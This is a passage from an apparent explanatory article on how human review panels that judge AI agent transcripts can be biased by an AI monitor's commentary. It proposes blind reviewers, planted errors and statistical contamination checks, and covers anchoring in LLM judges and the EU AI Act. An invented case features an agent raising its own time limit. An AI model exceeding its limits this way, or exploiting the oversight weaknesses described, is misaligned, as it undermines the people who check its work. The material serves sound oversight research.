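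Heeding a warning to be careful is easier than obeying an order to forget, but the people who checked Gemini's sentences over-relied on the AI despite repeated warnings. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to a language model's advice on two difficult sets of questions. A disclaimer that stayed on the screen worked best and didn't significantly slow people down, but it improved their decisions about when to rely on the model on only one of the two sets. People's confidence generally rose more after wrong decisions about relying on the model than after right ones, so asking reviewers whether a remark misled them is unlikely to reveal much.

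Training doesn't fully protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

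The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it. It also doesn't isolate over-reliance, since nobody worked without ChatGPT. Some of the gap may be the benefit the other doctors got from correct advice.

Professional training might protect against wrong advice without making people better at using good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The cadets followed an AI's wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but the cadets did not seem more willing to follow correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training.

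The most encouraging recent result came from a warning about particular cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a coloured traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

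The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which one helped. The traffic light is the more plausible cause because it showed doctors where to be careful. But it is another AI's verdict, and a wrong green light could make a bad recommendation more convincing.

Changing the voting form may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If Ben can accept the monitor's "violation" verdict with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the form favours accepting it. The panel should require the same amount of writing for either vote.

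### Keeping some reviewers blind

Reviewers don't have to ignore commentary they never see, so a panel can be split, with some members reading the transcript alone and others reading it with the monitor's commentary. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* divided its annotators in a similar way. The organisation should assign reviewers to the two groups at random, because those who volunteer to work without the monitor may already be more careful than their colleagues.

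Blind reviewers' files should not contain the monitor's remarks. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, had two people label the model's answers without knowing which experimental condition had produced them. One worked from a form that left out the condition's name and the result of an automatic filter, so that the blinding was "a property of the file and not of an instruction". A review panel would similarly remove the monitor's remarks and scores, and shuffle any queue sorted by suspicion. If the panel only provided a button to hide the remarks, it would be relying on each reviewer not to look.

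Even if the file omits the monitor's commentary, a blind reviewer can infer that a transcript was flagged if the panel receives only flagged transcripts. For example, a monitor might flag 100 of 1,000 transcripts, with violations in 60 of those 100 and in 18 of the other 900. The table shows how adding randomly chosen unflagged transcripts changes what a reviewer can infer from receiving a transcript.

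| Transcripts in the queue | Expected share with a violation |
|---|---|
| 100 flagged | 60% |
| 100 flagged, 100 unflagged | 31% |
| 100 flagged, 300 unflagged | 16.5% |
| All 1,000 | 7.8% |

A queue gives reviewers no clue about what the monitor flagged only if it contains flagged and unflagged transcripts in their natural proportions, and such a queue may be too long to read. A queue that is half flagged and half unflagged is still useful, because reviewers can't tell which transcripts the monitor flagged. The panel can also use it to estimate roughly how many violations the monitor missed. If the panel finds violations in 2 of the 100 unflagged transcripts in the queue, the best estimate is 18 among all 900 unflagged transcripts, although the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 63.

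Panel members who haven't seen the monitor's commentary remain blind to it only until discussion begins. A member who has seen it may repeat the monitor's argument without mentioning the source, as most of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment did with their agent's arguments. The panel should therefore record every vote before anyone speaks and use only those votes to measure the monitor's influence. It can still decide the case by the votes taken after discussion.

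A panel can trace that influence later if it logs, for each reviewer and transcript, which remarks appeared and when, which version of the monitor wrote them, and the time of every vote. Ben's entry might show "no violation" at 10:40, the remark about message 212 at 10:42, and "violation" at 10:43, with no return to the message in between. If the organisation later discovers that this version of the monitor confused download timeouts with time limits, it can find every vote the mistake may have affected.

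### Planted errors

A panel can learn how wrong remarks affect its members by planting some in transcripts with known answers, as the researchers did with the doctors. This is easier than collecting a monitor's real mistakes, because a good monitor makes few. One that is right 90% of the time makes about 40 mistakes in 400 transcripts, and someone would have to establish the right answer for all 400 to find them.

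Planted errors should include missing remarks as well as wrong ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search software for security flaws, distinguishes between errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the aid did not flag. In the invented case, the organisation could test for commission by adding a remark that wrongly describes a download timeout as a time limit, and for omission by deleting the correct remark from a transcript in which the agent raised its time limit.

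Realistic planted errors are hard to make. A remark that cites a nonexistent message tests little more than whether the reviewer is paying attention. A monitor's real mistakes are more likely to be plausible misreadings of difficult passages, so the best errors to plant may be ones the same monitor made in earlier rounds, or in repeated runs where it reached the wrong verdict.

The frequency of planted errors also matters. The doctors who received wrong advice got it on half their cases, and reviewers who see errors that often may quickly become suspicious. If the monitor is normally wrong one time in ten, a panel that plants errors much more often could underestimate how far reviewers trust the monitor in ordinary work. To match the normal rate, the panel would have to spread forty planted errors over about 400 transcripts, perhaps several months of reviewing.

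The organisation should tell reviewers that some remarks are deliberately false, but not which ones, and it must remove these planted cases from its published results. Knowing about them may make reviewers more careful. This helps if the planting continues, but if it stops after the test, reviewers may become less careful than they were during it.

Planted errors could also serve as training. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians practise with intentionally wrong AI recommendations and make an independent first assessment, but it does not test this advice.

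### A contamination check

With a split panel and planted errors, an organisation can estimate how many extra mistakes the remarks cause. In an invented check, six reviewers judge 40 transcripts with wrong remarks, mixed in with many others. Three reviewers see the remarks and three don't, which gives 120 judgements in each group. The blind reviewers are wrong 36 times (30%) and the exposed reviewers 54 times (45%), a difference of 15 percentage points. If all the judgements were independent,

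standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 120 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.062

95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.062

or about 3 to 27 points. The effect on majority votes would be larger. With independent errors, a majority of three blind reviewers would be wrong on 21.6% of these transcripts, and a majority of three exposed reviewers on 42.5%.

But the judgements are not independent, because the exposed reviewers all read the same 40 remarks. One very convincing remark can produce three errors at once. The check therefore has a sample of only 40 remarks, and a different 40 might have been more or less convincing.

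A simple remedy is to calculate the difference separately for each transcript. If all three exposed reviewers and one of the three blind reviewers were wrong, the difference for that transcript is 67 points. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 40 differences divided by √40. If that standard deviation were 50 points, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 30.5 points, and the panel could no longer rule out a difference of zero. Difficulty that affects both groups equally cancels out in the subtraction.

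Each reviewer also makes many judgements. If the blind reviewers' error rates were 20%, 30% and 40%, and the exposed reviewers' were 35%, 45% and 55%, an interval for the difference based on those six rates would run from about −8 to 38 points. The exposed group might contain weaker reviewers. Rotation reduces this problem by having each reviewer read 20 of the transcripts with remarks and the other 20 without, so a careless reviewer adds errors to both conditions. However, reviewers may apply a standard they learned from the remarks to their blind work, which would make the measured effect too small.

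A statistician could use a generalized linear mixed model to estimate variation among transcripts and among reviewers at the same time. The report AI 800-3 from NIST (the US standards agency that includes CAISI) recommends such models for measuring language models' performance on benchmarks. The same approach should work for human reviewers, though six people are too few to estimate precisely how much reviewers vary.

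The panel should decide how it will act on the result before seeing it. If the whole interval is above zero, the panel could let blind votes decide serious cases and show the remarks to the other reviewers later or in a weaker form. It shouldn't correct the exposed votes by subtracting 15 points, because the average doesn't show which votes were wrong. Before abandoning commentary, the panel also needs to run the same comparison on transcripts with *correct* remarks, since the gain there may outweigh the loss.

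The monitor may still influence reviewers even if the interval includes zero. Even with 120 independent judgements in each group, a check would detect a true 15-point effect only about two times in three. The panel can repeat the check with new transcripts and pool the results. After four rounds with the same average and a standard deviation of 50 points, the interval would narrow to about 7 to 23 points.

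### Is a second AI judge an independent check?

A second AI judge is cheaper than blind reviewers, but it is a poor substitute if it can see the first judge's verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models attempted 192,000 evaluations of 20 texts. When the prompt included a low score, supposedly from an earlier evaluation, seven of the eight gave lower scores on average, by 0.025 to 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

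As in the contamination check, the evaluations all concern the same 20 texts, so their large number is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers tested only low scores. The prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole drop. Newer models may respond differently.

The paper's most useful evidence for a review panel comes from 441 real cases in a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. Human reviewers judged that an earlier AI had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 then labelled the same cases with and without the earlier label in its prompt.

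| GPT-4.1's answer | Earlier label hidden | Earlier label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Same wrong label as the earlier AI | 65.8% | 81.5% |

Showing the earlier label roughly halved the number of corrections. But GPT-4.1 repeated the same mistake in almost two-thirds of the cases even when it couldn't see that label. Hiding the first judge's label prevents copying, but two models can still misread a case in the same way.

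Warnings had mixed effects on models too. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label for the 219 cases that the earlier AI had labelled correctly, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. When it was instructed to disregard such information, its accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. But when it scored a summary, the same instruction did not reduce the total effect of the earlier score, and asking it to reason step by step increased that effect. The paper therefore recommends leaving irrelevant earlier judgements out of the prompt where possible.

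A panel can still use a second judge to find cases for people to examine. If two models disagree without seeing each other's verdicts, at least one is wrong. Their agreement should not replace a blind human vote, because they may share the same mistake.

### What the rules require and what a panel can publish

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of this tendency, interpret the output correctly, and override it. The article does not require blind review or a test of whether reviewers over-rely on the system.

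For remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This is the article's closest equivalent to a split panel, but both people can know which match the system proposed.

None of these duties applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems used in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the first date from 2 August 2026. A monitor that advises on decisions about job applicants might fall into these categories, but one that only reads test transcripts for a research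 institute probably would not.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that because the Act focuses on providers, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments on warnings support this criticism, since people who know about over-reliance can still be misled.

There appears to be no official standard for blinding human graders to a monitor's remarks. The closest advice comes from Dubois and colleagues, who recommend that people who label cases for testing a monitor should ideally not see its output. Evaluation bodies have concentrated on automated testing. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, limits its best-practice document to automated evaluations, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft with a similar focus.

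Without a standard, a panel can at least publish how it worked. Its report should give the number of blind and exposed reviewers, when the exposed reviewers saw the monitor's remarks, how many transcripts were chosen because the monitor flagged them, and the result of any contamination check with its uncertainty interval. It should also list the two groups' votes separately. If the blind majority found violations in 12 of 60 transcripts and the exposed majority in 19, an outsider could see that at least seven findings depended on which group was voting.
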